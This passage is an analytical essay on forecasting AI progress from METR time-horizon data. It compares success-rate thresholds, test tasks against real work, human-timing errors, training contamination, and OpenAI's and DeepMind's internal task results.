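A target also needs a success rate. Marcus, who objects to the 50% bar, points out that METR's suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 4 hours is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a work-month at 80% comes two doublings after a work-month at 50%. That is 177 days later at the fastest rate in the first table and 393 days later at the slowest.

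With METR's logistic curve and the same fourfold gap, the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, so the 95% horizon would be 16 hours divided by 19, or about 50 minutes. The 95% horizon would then reach a work-month 4.2 doublings after the 50% horizon does, a delay of about one year at the fastest rate and more than two at the slowest. Both delays assume that the horizons at every success rate grow equally fast and that the logistic curve holds at 95%.

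### A fixed delay or a different slope

Most people who ask for a forecast date care about real work rather than METR's software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.

If horizons on real work are always 1/32 as long as horizons on the test suite, the real-work line on a log axis runs parallel to METR's, five doublings lower (32 is 2⁵), and reaches every target five doublings later. At four months per doubling, the delay is always 20 months. If the gap keeps growing, the two lines have different slopes and the delay is longer for harder targets. The next table starts from a test horizon of 16 hours and a real-work horizon of 30 minutes.

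| | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, doubling every 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| Real work, doubling every 4 months | 34 | 48 |
| Real work, doubling every 8 months | 67 | 96 |

So a large gap today is compatible with very different forecasts, depending on whether it stays the same size.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by rating their tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that they thought made real work harder. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, stresses that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests a fixed delay. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, instead stresses that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made that its headline.

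Witkin and Todd are both right about the data. Witkin's 30% is a level, while Todd's point is about the slope, and forecasting a date requires both. But the results only go up to early 2025, and none of the tasks was as messy as original research, so the trend lines may not be parallel for the work that matters most.

METR itself listed five ways its tasks differ from real-world tasks. Software can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the task environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it.

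#### Errors in the human times

Witkin's more serious complaint is about how METR timed people. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which he says rewarded slow work. But it also paid bonuses for success and speed, including one for the fastest time on a task, so participants had a reason to work quickly too.

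The effect on a forecast depends on which human times are wrong. If every time is twice as long as it should be, correcting them lowers all the horizons by one doubling and doesn't change the slope. The slope is wrong if the error grows with task length. Suppose the times for one-minute tasks are right and those for 16-hour tasks are four times too long. The apparent ten doublings between them are really eight, so a measured doubling time of 100 days is really 125.

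Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the answers in training, since about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. If this helped every model equally, it would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but newer models may have benefited more. When METR counted only private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, which is 0.74 doublings, or about two months at the fastest rate. A correction of that size would make little difference to a forecast that was wrong by years.

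#### OpenAI's internal tasks

Companies' records of their own work provide a more direct comparison. OpenAI published success rates for its coding agents on researchers' real tasks in September 2026 and updated them in November, and Google DeepMind published similar data for a single period. From these, Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.)

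He compares them with the horizons that the ECI implies, counting five points as one doubling. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, while the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. At four months per doubling, the gaps equal about 20 months, about 21 months and at least 27 months.

Part of the gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to the work, so if OpenAI's task lengths assume someone who knows the code, a tenfold difference is unsurprising. Naam acknowledges this and correctly replies that the gap is 33-fold, but removing a factor of ten leaves only 1.7 doublings, or seven months. His benchmark figure is also an estimate from another index rather than a measured horizon.

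Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's update, allow a rough check. Since March, success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours had risen from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of 4 to 8 hours from 13% to 35%. Treating these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and running METR's kind of success curve through each pair, gives:

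| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the same data, horizons at a 50% success rate grow almost as fast as METR's, but horizons at 80% hardly grow because the success curve became shallower even as agents got much better at long tasks. Naam's widening gap may therefore be mostly a gap in reliability. This calculation uses only two task lengths, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below both, so the 19-month figure could easily be wrong.

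OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If they assigned harder work as the models improved, the success rates understate the progress. The mix of tasks strongly affects the overall rate, because agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

#### Work without a measurable horizon

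Some kinds of work have no trend line to extend. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the organisation's own tasks, and none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Zero has no logarithm, so a forecaster can't express a complete failure as a number of doublings, or tell whether the models might succeed after one more doubling or after ten.

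Agents can also do better than their measured time horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, points out that agents have built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the jobs had unusually precise specifications. AI may already be able to do month-long software projects of that kind, but nobody has even one data point from which to calculate when it will be able to design a useful evaluation.
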